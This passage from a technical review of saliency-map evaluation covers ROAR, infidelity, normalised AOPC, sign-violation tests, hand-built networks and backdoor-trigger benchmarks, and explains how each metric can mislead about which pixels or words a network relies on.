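The more serious objection is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their own demonstration raises doubt about this argument. They generated data with 16 features, all affected by a shared random disturbance, but only four of which carry information about the label. They deleted the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. A fitted linear model lost accuracy early, but retrained models lost none until informative features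 were deleted. They treat the early loss as a false sign that the deleted features mattered. But a linear model fitted to such data does rely on the uninformative features, because it can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. A retrained model can do the subtraction with the four features that remain. On this reading, ROAR shows which features are needed to learn the task, which is a fact about the data rather than the original network.

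Song and colleagues illustrate the same gap precisely with an image of two pixels, each set by a coin toss. The label equals the first pixel. Suppose a network relies on the second pixel and a faithful map points to it. ROAR removes that pixel and trains a new network, which can still predict the label from the first pixel, so the map gets a bad score. A map that always points to the first pixel, whatever the original network does, gets a perfect score.

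They also tested whether ROAR favours smooth maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses nothing but the map itself. In symbols, if $A$ is the map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map, $Z$ the network and method behind it, and $X$ the image, then

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine maps and three levels of removal. Another smoothing filter did so in 74. The results were similar (78 and 76) for ROAD, a successor that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours to make the damage less conspicuous.

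This isn't conclusive on its own, because some of the blurred maps may really rank the pixels better. Averaging noisy measurements also adds no information, yet it gives a better estimate. That explanation can't apply to the random rectangles, which contain no information about the network and still beat random pixels by more than 40 percentage points when half the image is removed. A smooth map should therefore have to beat random blocks, not only random pixels. Gradient maps may do poorly on ROAR partly because they are scattered, though Hooker's random baseline was scattered too.

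*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes another approach, which is to train the network on data with parts already missing so that the same network can be used for every later test. This helps only if the network people use was trained this way, and random gaps during training may not resemble the gaps that a particular map produces. Training on gaps also doesn't prevent deliberate cheating. Hsia and colleagues examined EVAL-X, which scores highlighted words with a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. A method can get an optimal score by encoding the label in its choice of words, for example by highlighting a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one.

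The damage would also disappear if the changes were too small to notice. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) replaces deletion with an adversarial attack that moves each pixel by a single brightness level, in the direction that the gradient indicates will hurt the prediction most. Such an image stays very close to the original. But if $S$ is the set of changed pixels and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change, the expected fall in the output is about

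$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

and for any number of pixels this sum is largest when $S$ contains the pixels with the largest gradients. To the extent that the approximation holds, the magnitude of the gradient is the best possible map on this test, even when the output has levelled off.

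## What does a more complex network reveal about a metric?

A test that favours the gradient by construction will give gradient maps good scores on any network, shallow or deep. This suggests checking a metric by changing the network while keeping the metric and the attribution methods fixed.

On a linear model, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the measured effect of removal are identical, and Ancona and colleagues found nearly the same on a very shallow film-review classifier. A gradient map deserves its high score there, but a metric biased towards gradients would award the same score. To separate a sound metric from a biased one, we need a network on which the gradient is wrong. For a single feature, the size of the error is

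$$\text{Gap}_i = \Big| \, x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} - \big( f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \{i\}}) \big) \Big|$$

where removing a feature means setting it to zero. The gap is zero on a linear model and can grow when the output saturates or folds back on itself. (If features can replace each other, as in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the comparison must also include removing them together.)

A complexity stress test scores the same methods on a series of networks with growing gaps. If the metric measures the effect of removal, the gradient map's score should get worse as the gap grows, while a map that stays accurate should keep its score. If the gradient map's score stays high, the metric measures something else, such as the response to tiny changes. If every score falls, including that of a random map, the networks probably differ in more than the gap.

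### A tent folded ten times

The tent map is a small function that makes this easy to calculate. It sends $x$ to $2x$ up to one half and to $2 - 2x$ above it, so its graph rises from 0 to 1 and comes back down to 0. Two ReLU units compute it:

$$T(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

If we feed the output into a second copy, the graph has two peaks. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks and the steepness. Ten copies in a row give 1,024 straight pieces, each about 0.001 wide with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, while the output still stays between 0 and 1.

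For the input $x = 0.3$ and a baseline of 0, one copy gives an output of 0.6 with a slope of 2, so gradient times input correctly gives 0.6. Ten copies give an output of 0.8 with a slope of −1,024, so gradient times input gives about −307, even though the output cannot change by more than 1. Integrated Gradients, if computed exactly, gives 0.8.

The table shows the infidelity of these maps for Gaussian noise with two standard deviations and for setting the feature to zero. Infidelity treats a map as a slope, so the Integrated Gradients score is divided by 0.3. The all-zero map, which always predicts no change, serves as a reference.

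| Copies | Map (as a slope) | Noise 0.00001 | Noise 0.02 | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient and Integrated Gradients (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | All-zero map | 0.0000000004 | 0.0016 | 0.36 |
| 10 | Gradient (−1,024) | 0 | 420 | 94,864 |
| 10 | Integrated Gradients (2.67) | 0.000105 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 10 | All-zero map | 0.000105 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

With noise of standard deviation 0.00001, the gradient gets a perfect score at both depths. The nearest fold in the deep network is about 0.0002 from the input, or twenty standard deviations, so the noise almost never reaches it. An analyst who used only this setting would conclude that the gradient explains the deep network as well as the shallow one, and better than Integrated Gradients does.

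Noise of 0.02 spreads over dozens of pieces. The gradient predicts changes of around 20, because $1{,}024 \times 0.02 \approx 20$, but the real changes never exceed 1. The mean squared error is about $1{,}024^2 \times 0.02^2 \approx 419$, plus 0.17 for the real variation in the output. This is about 2,400 times the error of the all-zero map.

With the same noise level of 0.02, the metric gave an almost perfect score to the wrong ranking on the exponential function, whose output levels off smoothly. So noise can be large enough for the metric to detect folds but still far too small for it to detect saturation. Detection depends on the size of the noise relative to the distance over which the slope changes. If we stacked about fourteen tents, the metric would begin to detect the folds even with noise of 0.00001.

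Integrated Gradients does no better than the all-zero map in the noise column. No single slope describes how this function responds to noise of 0.02, so the best map for that test is close to zero. Integrated Gradients correctly describes the difference between the input and the baseline, which the noise test doesn't measure.

A deletion test needs at least two features, since it scores only their order. We therefore add a second feature that contributes $3x_2$, with $x_2 = 1$. With one tent, the slopes are 2 and 3, which rank the features correctly. With eight tents, the first slope is 256, so the gradient ranks the first feature on top, although it contributes 0.8 and the second contributes 3. Deleting the features in that order takes the output from 3.8 to 3 and then 0. The outputs after each deletion average 1.5, compared with 0.4 for the correct order, so the test detects the error.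 But with ten tents, the first slope is −1,024, so the gradient ranks the first feature last and gets a perfect score by luck. A stress test therefore has to average over many inputs, and preferably several depths.

### Infidelity on rougher and smoother networks

People don't train classifiers to compute stacked tent functions, and the analysis of shattered gradients covered networks before training. Measurements on real networks give less clear-cut results.

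When Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in Inception with smoother units and infidelity fell, they tested the slope version of Integrated Gradients with Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.03. They explain the fall by calmer gradients in the smoother network, which fits the tent example. They also made the network rougher, by replacing its trained weights with random ones from the top layer down, and averaged the infidelity over ten images:

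| Inception layers with random weights | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 |
| Final layer | 0.000002 |
| Final layer and one block | 0.20 |
| Final layer and two blocks | 17,916 |
| All layers | 3,497 |

The large jump is in the expected direction, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that random weights made the function less smooth. But in the second row, randomising the final layer made the score fifty times better, and it's hard to see why the map would have become more faithful. More likely, the random layer produced smaller outputs. Infidelity is in squared units of output, so multiplying a network's output by 10 multiplies the infidelity of its gradient map by 100, although the map is as accurate as before. The jump to 17,916 may also be partly a change of scale.

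On BERT, a transformer for text, the infidelity stayed below $10^{-16}$ whichever layers the researchers randomised. They take this as a sign that the explanations are trustworthy and the function is smoother. But an infidelity of $5 \times 10^{-17}$ corresponds to a typical output error of seven billionths, which is less than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic on numbers near 1. Most likely the noise barely changed the output, in which case any reasonable map would have scored well.

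The test of the contribution version of Integrated Gradients used a single perturbation, the whole difference between the input and the baseline. Completeness guarantees an error of zero for that perturbation, so the infidelity of 2.84 on the trained Inception network measures how badly the software approximated the integral. Folds make the integral hard to approximate. On ten tents, an attribution computed from the average of 50 gradients between 0 and 0.3 can only be a multiple of 12.3, because every gradient is 1,024 or −1,024, and the true answer is 0.8. An apparent failure of Integrated Gradients on a complex network may therefore result from taking too few steps.

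### Scores from different networks have different ranges

Removal scores have their own problem of scale. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate it with two linear models of four features, each equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1, and the weights are a perfectly faithful map for both. Removing the features of $f_1$ in the correct order lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the average comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ the average is 0.90. The second map gets a better score only because its model relies mostly on one feature.

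Interactions between features also affect the highest comprehensiveness score a ranking can get. If a model computes $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$, removing only one feature of a pair doesn't change the output, and no order of removal can score above 0.6. With "and" in place of "or", the maximum is 0.925. Comprehensiveness would therefore fall in a study that moved from the "and" model to the "or" model, even if it used the best possible ranking for each.

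Edin and colleagues remove this effect by finding the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal can reach on the given model and input:

$$\text{Normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both linear models then score 1. Finding the range requires a search, and trying every order is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, the search keeps a handful of the most promising partial orders at each step. This took about a minute on one graphics processor for a text of a hundred words, and about ten minutes for a text of 512 word pieces. Keeping five partial orders was not enough for news articles, which needed 1,000.

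They applied this to twelve text classifiers and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores often changed which classifier seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but seldom changed the order of methods within one classifier. On long Yelp reviews, for example, the rank correlation between raw and normalised sufficiency was 0.47 across classifiers and 0.97 across methods. The correlation was lower across classifiers than across methods in nine of the ten comparisons.

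Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models. A complexity stress test makes the same kind of comparison, so it needs normalised scores or some other common reference. But normalising doesn't make the metric valid. A normalised score of 1 goes to the deletion order with the best raw score, and if the network behaves strangely on damaged text, that order will reflect the strange behaviour.

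Real differences may also remain after normalising. On the same long reviews, the best method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT classifier and 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as features acting independently, but they haven't verified this.

### Sign errors in attention models

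*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct experiment on depth. It starts from the minimal requirement that removing the feature with the largest score in a map should lower the network's confidence if the score is positive and raise it if the score is negative.

Let $x^*$ be the feature with the largest score in absolute value, $w(x^*)$ its score, and $f$ the confidence in the predicted class. The test measures

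$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus x^*})$$

and counts a violation when $w(x^*) \cdot \Delta C < 0$, that is, when the sign of the score is opposite to the effect. To limit the influence of damaged inputs, they removed features in three ways (cutting them out, hiding them from the attention mechanism, or replacing them with a mask or zeros) and averaged the results. The experiments covered nine explanation methods, eight architectures and nine datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and answering questions about images.

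Raw attention weights did badly on BUTD and LXMERT, two models that answer questions about images. In about 40 percent of cases, the top-ranked feature had the wrong sign, so the image region that the map presented as the main reason for the answer had often lowered the network's confidence. Attention multiplied by its gradient made this error far less often. Yet raw attention scored as well or better on sufficiency and on a measure of how fast accuracy falls as features are removed.

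Liu and colleagues grouped inputs to LXMERT by violation rate and compared the groups' scores to test whether older metrics could detect the problem. The score distributions were almost the same at violation rates of 0 and 1. They think this is because the older metrics average over many features, so a single wrong sign on a top-ranked feature has little effect.

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a feature as harmful to the prediction. Liu and colleagues tested how much of the gradient's benefit comes from its sign:

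| Map | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The gradient's sign alone helps a good deal, as expected. Its size alone helps at least as much, which is more surprising because those scores are all positive, like attention. The size must have moved a different feature to the top, one that more often supported the prediction. In these models, the gradient contains useful information about both direction and importance.

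They then added nonlinear layers to four fairly small text classifiers and repeated the test on two sets of reviews. Violations rose with the number of layers for almost every method on both sets. This supports the idea that depth makes explanations worse. It is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models because the task and basic design stayed the same. But the extra layers may also have changed the classifiers' accuracy and confidence.

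The comparison between simpler attention models and transformers points the same way, but with more complications. These are averages over all the models and datasets in each group:

| Map | Violations, simpler models | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, simpler models | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 | 0.248 | 0.136 |
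| Gradient × input | 0.121 | 0.501 | 0.310 | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 | 0.370 | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 | 0.359 | 0.127 |

On transformers, the signs of the two methods based on input gradients were little better than random. Comprehensiveness, the older metric, also reflected the difficulty of these networks in this case, as the advantage of Integrated Gradients over a random map shrank from 0.31 to 0.09. Its ranking of methods is less convincing, because it placed raw attention slightly above attention times gradient on transformers, although raw attention had the wrong sign 45 percent of the time and attention times gradient 29 percent. A version of attention times gradient that combines all the layers did best on transformers on both measures, at 0.212 and 0.318.

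The transformers in this study only answered questions about images, while the simpler group also classified text, so the difference could come partly from the task. Integrated Gradients had violations in only 4 percent of cases on BUTD, a larger model that works with images and questions, and in 23 percent on a small convolutional text classifier with one attention layer. If complexity alone determined how misleading a map is, BUTD should have had more violations than the small classifier. The models also had different tasks and kinds of features, and removing a region of a photograph is a different intervention from removing a word.

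The violation test also has gaps. On $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, removing either feature changes nothing, so no map can be in violation. On the exponential function with two features, the gradient ranks the wrong feature first, but removing that feature still lowers the output, so the map passes. The test therefore tends to miss saturation. It also doesn't measure how severe the folding is. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input has the wrong sign on every falling piece of the stacked tents, and these pieces cover half of all inputs whether there is one tent or ten. The violation test is a useful addition to removal scores but can't replace them.

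### Comparisons across image architectures

Comparing unrelated architectures can show whether a result is general, but it can't isolate the effect of depth because the architectures also differ in many other ways. The largest comparison of this kind is *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues. They scored 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, using two convolutional networks and a transformer for each kind of data.

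The 11 faithfulness metrics disagreed about equally on every image network. The standard deviation of a method's rank across the metrics averaged 3.35 places on ResNet-50, 3.31 on EfficientNet and 3.45 on the transformer. The amount of disagreement also varied between methods. The metrics agreed more closely than chance in every setting for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data, but in only a third of the settings for Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline.

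The rankings of methods were mostly stable across networks, except for the Grad-CAM family, which depends on what the last layers represent, and layer-wise relevance propagation, whose rules have to change for transformers. Stable rankings are convenient for someone choosing a method, but they are weak evidence that the metrics are valid. A metric that gives high scores to speckled maps would also produce stable rankings, as long as the same methods always produce speckled maps. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark compares methods with each other and doesn't establish how faithful any of them is.

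The plain gradient wasn't generally overrated in this benchmark. On images its average faithfulness rank was 10.7 of 17, compared with 7.5 for Integrated Gradients and 5.9 for Expected Gradients. A single method's rank could also vary sharply between metrics. Raw attention, for example, ranked first on infidelity and last on a metric that removes whole segments of the image.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, identified a confounder in comparisons like this one. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of a network from the final convolutional layer to the output, while a gradient map at the pixels explains the whole network. Grad-CAM therefore explains a much shallower network, even when both methods are applied to the same model.

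To compare the methods fairly, they split each network in two, treated the first part as fixed preprocessing, and applied every method to the second part. They repeated this with the split at the input, at a middle layer and at the last layer. The test images were grids of four photographs, and the network's connections were cut so that each photograph could influence only its own class score. Any positive attribution outside the photograph for the class being explained was therefore an error. When the methods were applied to the same layers, some of the apparent differences between them essentially vanished.

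The first experiments used VGG11 and ResNet-18, which have 11 and 18 layers. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, repeated them on VGG19, ResNet-152 and several other convolutional networks, and the main trends carried over. This supports the use of small networks for such tests. But the finding concerns where the scores fall in a grid of photographs, and a gradient map could place its scores in the right photograph and still rank the pixels inside it badly. Smoothing the maps also helped much more on some architectures than others, so depth is not the only aspect of a network's design that matters.

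### What a complete map cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a general class of methods, those that have the completeness property and are linear. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose someone sees the map and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that raising a feature slightly will increase the output or that it will decrease it. The decision rule has a sensitivity, the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and a specificity, the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over the models in the class. The theorem is that

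$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

for any rule based on the map. A coin toss also achieves 1, so in the worst case the map is no better than guessing.

The condition is that the class of models must include piecewise linear functions that can behave one way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

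At $x = 0.3$, networks of eight and ten stacked tents both output 0.8, and both output 0 at the baseline. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal this change in output, so Integrated Gradients gives 0.8 for both networks. But the slope is 256 with eight tents and −1,024 with ten, so a very small increase in the feature raises the output of one network and lowers the output of the other, and you can't tell which from the score.

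The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is reliable for this purpose if the change is small enough, which on ten tents means less than about 0.0002 downwards or 0.0008 upwards. In their experiments with trained models, common attribution methods often came close to random guessing, and did better on tabular data than on images.

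The theorem shows that complete and linear attribution methods can fail at inferring how a model responds to changes in a feature, if the class of models is rich. It doesn't show that they fail on every network, or that they misstate the difference from the baseline, which Integrated Gradients gets exactly right in both tent networks. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

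A good completeness score can't support a claim about local behaviour, however large the network. Answering a specific question may not require a saliency map. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that changing the feature and running the model again can outperform more complicated methods.

### Confounders and controls

A more complex network usually differs from a simple one in other ways that also affect the scores, such as accuracy and confidence. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the confidence on the full input, so a network that is 0.6 confident has less room for a high score than one that is 0.99 confident. Mehrpanah and colleagues controlled for accuracy by stopping training at a fixed level. Rao and colleagues held confidence roughly constant by using only photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained with ten random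 seeds per dataset, and the results still varied among networks of equal sharpness, probably because of the initial weights, so one network per level of complexity is too few.

Another confounder is fragility to removal. Suppose that removing random features lowers a simple network's confidence by 0.1 and removing the gradient's top features lowers it by 0.3. In a complex network that loses most of its confidence when any features are removed, the drops might be 0.70 and 0.75. The gradient's raw comprehensiveness has risen from 0.3 to 0.75, but its advantage over a random choice has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.05. Each network in the series therefore needs its own random map for comparison. The random map should also have the same texture as the real one, because removing scattered pixels affects a network differently from removing compact patches.

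The third problem is how to measure complexity. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) ranked four image networks by their number of parameters and found that model size mattered less than the complexity of the data. By parameter count, DenseNet121 (121 layers, 7.0 million parameters) is simpler than ResNet18 (18 layers, 11.2 million parameters). The networks' accuracies were well matched, between 94.5 and 95.2 percent, but the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and size.

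Depth isn't an ideal measure either. On this range, a network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs can compute the same function as ten stacked tents, which need only 20 units. The two networks then have the same gradients and the same effects of removal. Conversely, ten layers of ReLUs that pass a positive number through unchanged have a slope of 1 everywhere. The gradient is misleading because of the function's shape, so a stress test should measure that shape directly, through the gap between the gradient's prediction and the effect of removal, or through how much the gradient changes between nearby inputs.

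With these controls in place, the researcher can choose the question before looking at any scores, for example how removing a feature changes the output relative to a stated baseline. The perturbations must be large enough to test this, and should include joint removals where features may replace each other. Dividing infidelity by the score of the all-zero map makes it comparable across networks with different output scales. For Integrated Gradients, the researcher should increase the number of steps until the attribution scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. All methods should explain the same layers.

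On ten tents, setting the feature to zero reveals that the gradient no longer describes what the feature contributes, but adding noise of 0.00001 does not. When the feature is set to zero, the gradient's infidelity is about 148,000 times that of the all-zero map, while Integrated Gradients stays at 0. With the noise, the gradient's infidelity is 0 and Integrated Gradients is no better than the all-zero map.

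## What happens when the right answer is known in advance?

We could easily see which scores were wrong for the stacked tents because we wrote the function ourselves and could calculate what the feature contributed. Nobody can do this for an ordinary trained network. If gradient maps keep their high scores as networks become more complex, the metric may be biased towards gradients, or the gradient may still describe those networks well. If the scores fall, the maps may have become worse, or the networks may react more strangely to damaged inputs. To choose between these explanations, we need independent knowledge of what the network relies on.

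Researchers can know the right answer in advance by setting a network's weights by hand, planting a feature during training, training on artificial images whose labels follow a known rule, or replacing the network with a model that people can read. The answer is usually less certain when the model is more like those in real use.

### Networks with hand-set weights

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built four small long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. Instead of training the networks, Hao chose their weights so that each solved its task perfectly by a known procedure. One network checks whether a string has more a's than b's. Two others check whether a string contains an a followed later by a b, or one of three similar pairs. One does this with counters,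 and the other simulates an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. The fourth keeps track of open brackets and predicts which one must close next.

All five attribution methods Hao tried failed to give the expected map on some of these networks. On the bracket network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave every symbol a score of zero, because the unit that stores the latest open bracket is fully saturated. On the automaton network, the plain gradient and gradient times input credited only the last symbol, although both symbols are needed to form a pair.

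Some of the failures are less serious than they look. Each symbol enters the counting network as two numbers, one for a and one for b, and their derivatives are equal and opposite. Hao added the derivatives to get one score per symbol, so the plain gradient was zero everywhere even though the derivatives had the right signs. In the string aacb, occlusion and gradient times input scored both a's zero on the pairs network with counters. Either a can replace the other, so this is the same disagreement about how to assign credit as with $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

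The effect of saturation is clearer. When the counting network reads an a, it adds $\tanh(u)$ to its counter, where $u$ is a constant that Hao could set. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so the contribution approaches 1 as $u$ grows, but gradient times input for this step is $u\,(1 - \tanh^2 u)$, which shrinks to nothing:

| $u$ | Amount added to the counter | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
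| 0.6 | 0.537 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.000004 |

Hao varied $u$ in the pairs network with counters, which did not change the network's classifications. On the string accb, credit moved from the a to the b as $u$ rose, and at $u = 8$ the gradient times input map went blank. The Integrated Gradients maps did not go blank, but they differed visibly among $u = 8$, 16 and 64, although the counter steps of these three networks differ by less than 0.001.

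Hao takes this as evidence that nearly identical networks can get different maps. But the networks are nearly identical only on real strings, and Integrated Gradients also uses the inputs between zero and the string. A tenth of the way from zero to the string, the counter step is 0.66 for $u = 8$ and practically 1 for $u = 64$. The maps may therefore reflect a real difference between the networks that testing them on strings would not reveal.

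Layer-wise relevance propagation had a similar problem in the counting network. As Hao saturated the network's gates further, the network still classified all 1,000 test strings correctly. But the share of strings in which the method assigned only zeros to an opening stretch with as many a's as b's rose from 22.0 to 99.8 percent.

The deletion test is also fair on these networks, because a string with a symbol removed is still a valid string. Hao repeatedly removed the symbol with the highest score, recomputed the map, and stopped when no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, where lower is better.

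| Map | Pairs network with counters | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

This test scored the gradient maps that missed relevant symbols about as badly as random ones, but it is worse at detecting omissions. In aacb, removing the b destroys the only kind of pair present, so a map that highlights the b and ignores both a's gets the best possible score.

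*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scaled this approach up to a convolutional network with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. The network takes images of coloured patches on a plain background and counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. Every pixel in a patch counts equally, so the correct map covers all the patches, with positive scores for the colour in question and negative scores for the others. Integrated Gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the images' background, a very dark grey.

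They also graded three metrics. For each metric, they computed the rank correlation between its ranking of attribution methods and the ranking by agreement with the correct map, using two versions of the network. One version ignores any colour it has no detector for, and the other responds to such colours through random connections, to imitate a trained network on unfamiliar inputs.

| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
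|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable response, the insertion ranking was essentially unrelated to the correct one. This is direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs can ruin a metric. The size of the effect is less informative, because Zhang and colleagues chose the unpredictable response themselves. Even without it, insertion agreed only moderately with the correct ranking. This may be partly because the reference score rewards a map for covering every relevant pixel, while insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels.

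### Features planted during training

A trained network is more realistic, but good accuracy doesn't prove that it uses the features the researchers intended. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A map that gave the centre no importance would be right about this network, but it would count as wrong on a benchmark based on the design of the images.

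A backdoor makes the network much more likely to rely on the intended feature. The researcher adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images the same wrong label. After training, the trigger makes the network choose that label, so a saliency map for an image with the trigger should highlight it.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* uses backdoors because of a problem it calls random dominance, in which random maps score better than real ones on deletion tests. In its opening example, a network classified a piece of computer code as containing a security flaw with complete confidence. Deleting the 20 percent of words with the highest plain gradient scores lowered that confidence by 72.33 percentage points, and deleting the top words from Integrated Gradients lowered it by 72.39. Deleting a random 20 percent lowered it more, by 88.13 points.

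The same thing happened on two whole image datasets, which is stronger evidence than one piece of code. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, random deletion did better than most of the ten attribution methods. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the older tests worked well and clearly favoured Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

Unfamiliar inputs are a likely cause. A detector labelled 10.15 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images as out-of-distribution. It gave the same label to 64.24 percent of images with the top-ranked pixels deleted, 58.66 percent of images made by pasting those pixels into an image of another class, and 99.99 percent of images made by pasting them onto a black image. The 10.15 percent for original images suggests that the detector is imperfect, but the differences are large.

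The study's three replacement tests avoid deletion. Each produces a series of networks or images in which the right map should change in a predictable way, and then measures the Pearson correlation between two curves:

$$\rho(P, S) = \frac{\text{cov}(P, S)}{\sigma_P \, \sigma_S}$$

To track a backdoor as it forms, the researchers train a clean network further on data in which 5 percent of the images carry a white square, and save copies along the way. For one image with the square, $P$ is the probability each copy assigns to the planted label, and $S$ is the share of the square's pixels that rank in the top 10 percent of the saliency map. Both should rise as the network learns the backdoor.

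In the **growing trigger** test, the network stays fixed while the part of the square shown in the image grows from 10 percent to all of it. Again, the probability and the map's coverage of the square should rise together.

The ordinary training test has no trigger. It compares how much the network's loss and the map each change from one saved copy to the next. When the loss settles, the map should too.

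The study illustrates each test with a few examples:

| Test | Map | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Growing backdoor | Plain gradient | 0.979 |
| Growing backdoor | LIME | 0.607 |
| Growing trigger | Integrated Gradients | 0.948 |
| Growing trigger | Plain gradient | −0.880 |
| Ordinary training | Plain gradient | 0.814 |
| Ordinary training | Kernel SHAP | 0.286 |

The plain gradient gets a nearly perfect score in one row and a negative score close to the worst possible in another. Saturation could explain the negative score, though the study doesn't test this. Suppose the score for the planted label is $\min(1, 2s)$, where $s$ is the fraction of the square present in the image. The slope is 2 until half the square is present and 0 after that, so a gradient map would stop highlighting the square once the label's score reached 1. Integrated Gradients would not have this problem. It averaged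 0.62 over all three tests on CIFAR-10, while occlusion and a variant that averages the squares of Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image each averaged 0.71.

Replacing deletion with correlation creates a new weakness, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the curves are. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 while the map's coverage rises from 1 to 2 to 3 percent, the correlation is 1, although the map misses nearly the whole square. A map that covers 90, 91 and 90 percent of the square gets a correlation of 0. In the growing trigger test, an edge detector might also do well, since more of the square's outline appears with each step. The growing backdoor test prevents this, because its image never changes. The ordinary training test doesn't check whether a map highlights the right features.

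As a practical check, the researchers trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes against coastal backgrounds and cats against bedroom backgrounds. It was 90.10 percent accurate on backgrounds alone and 58.45 percent accurate on objects alone, so they took the background as the correct answer. The noise-averaged variant, which had done better on the trend tests, matched this answer far more closely than Integrated Gradients (0.81 against 0.25 on a measure of visual similarity). In their example, Integrated Gradients marked both the sky and the aeroplane.

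But when the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the classifier's predictions followed the background in only 64.55 percent of the images. The objects must have influenced many of its decisions, so a map that marked both object and background may have been more accurate than the map the test counted as correct.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) set out four requirements for tests of attribution methods. A test should leave the network unchanged, keep the inputs close to the training data, provide an answer researchers can verify, and use a score that changes when a map gets worse. They object that an earlier backdoor benchmark could not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction.

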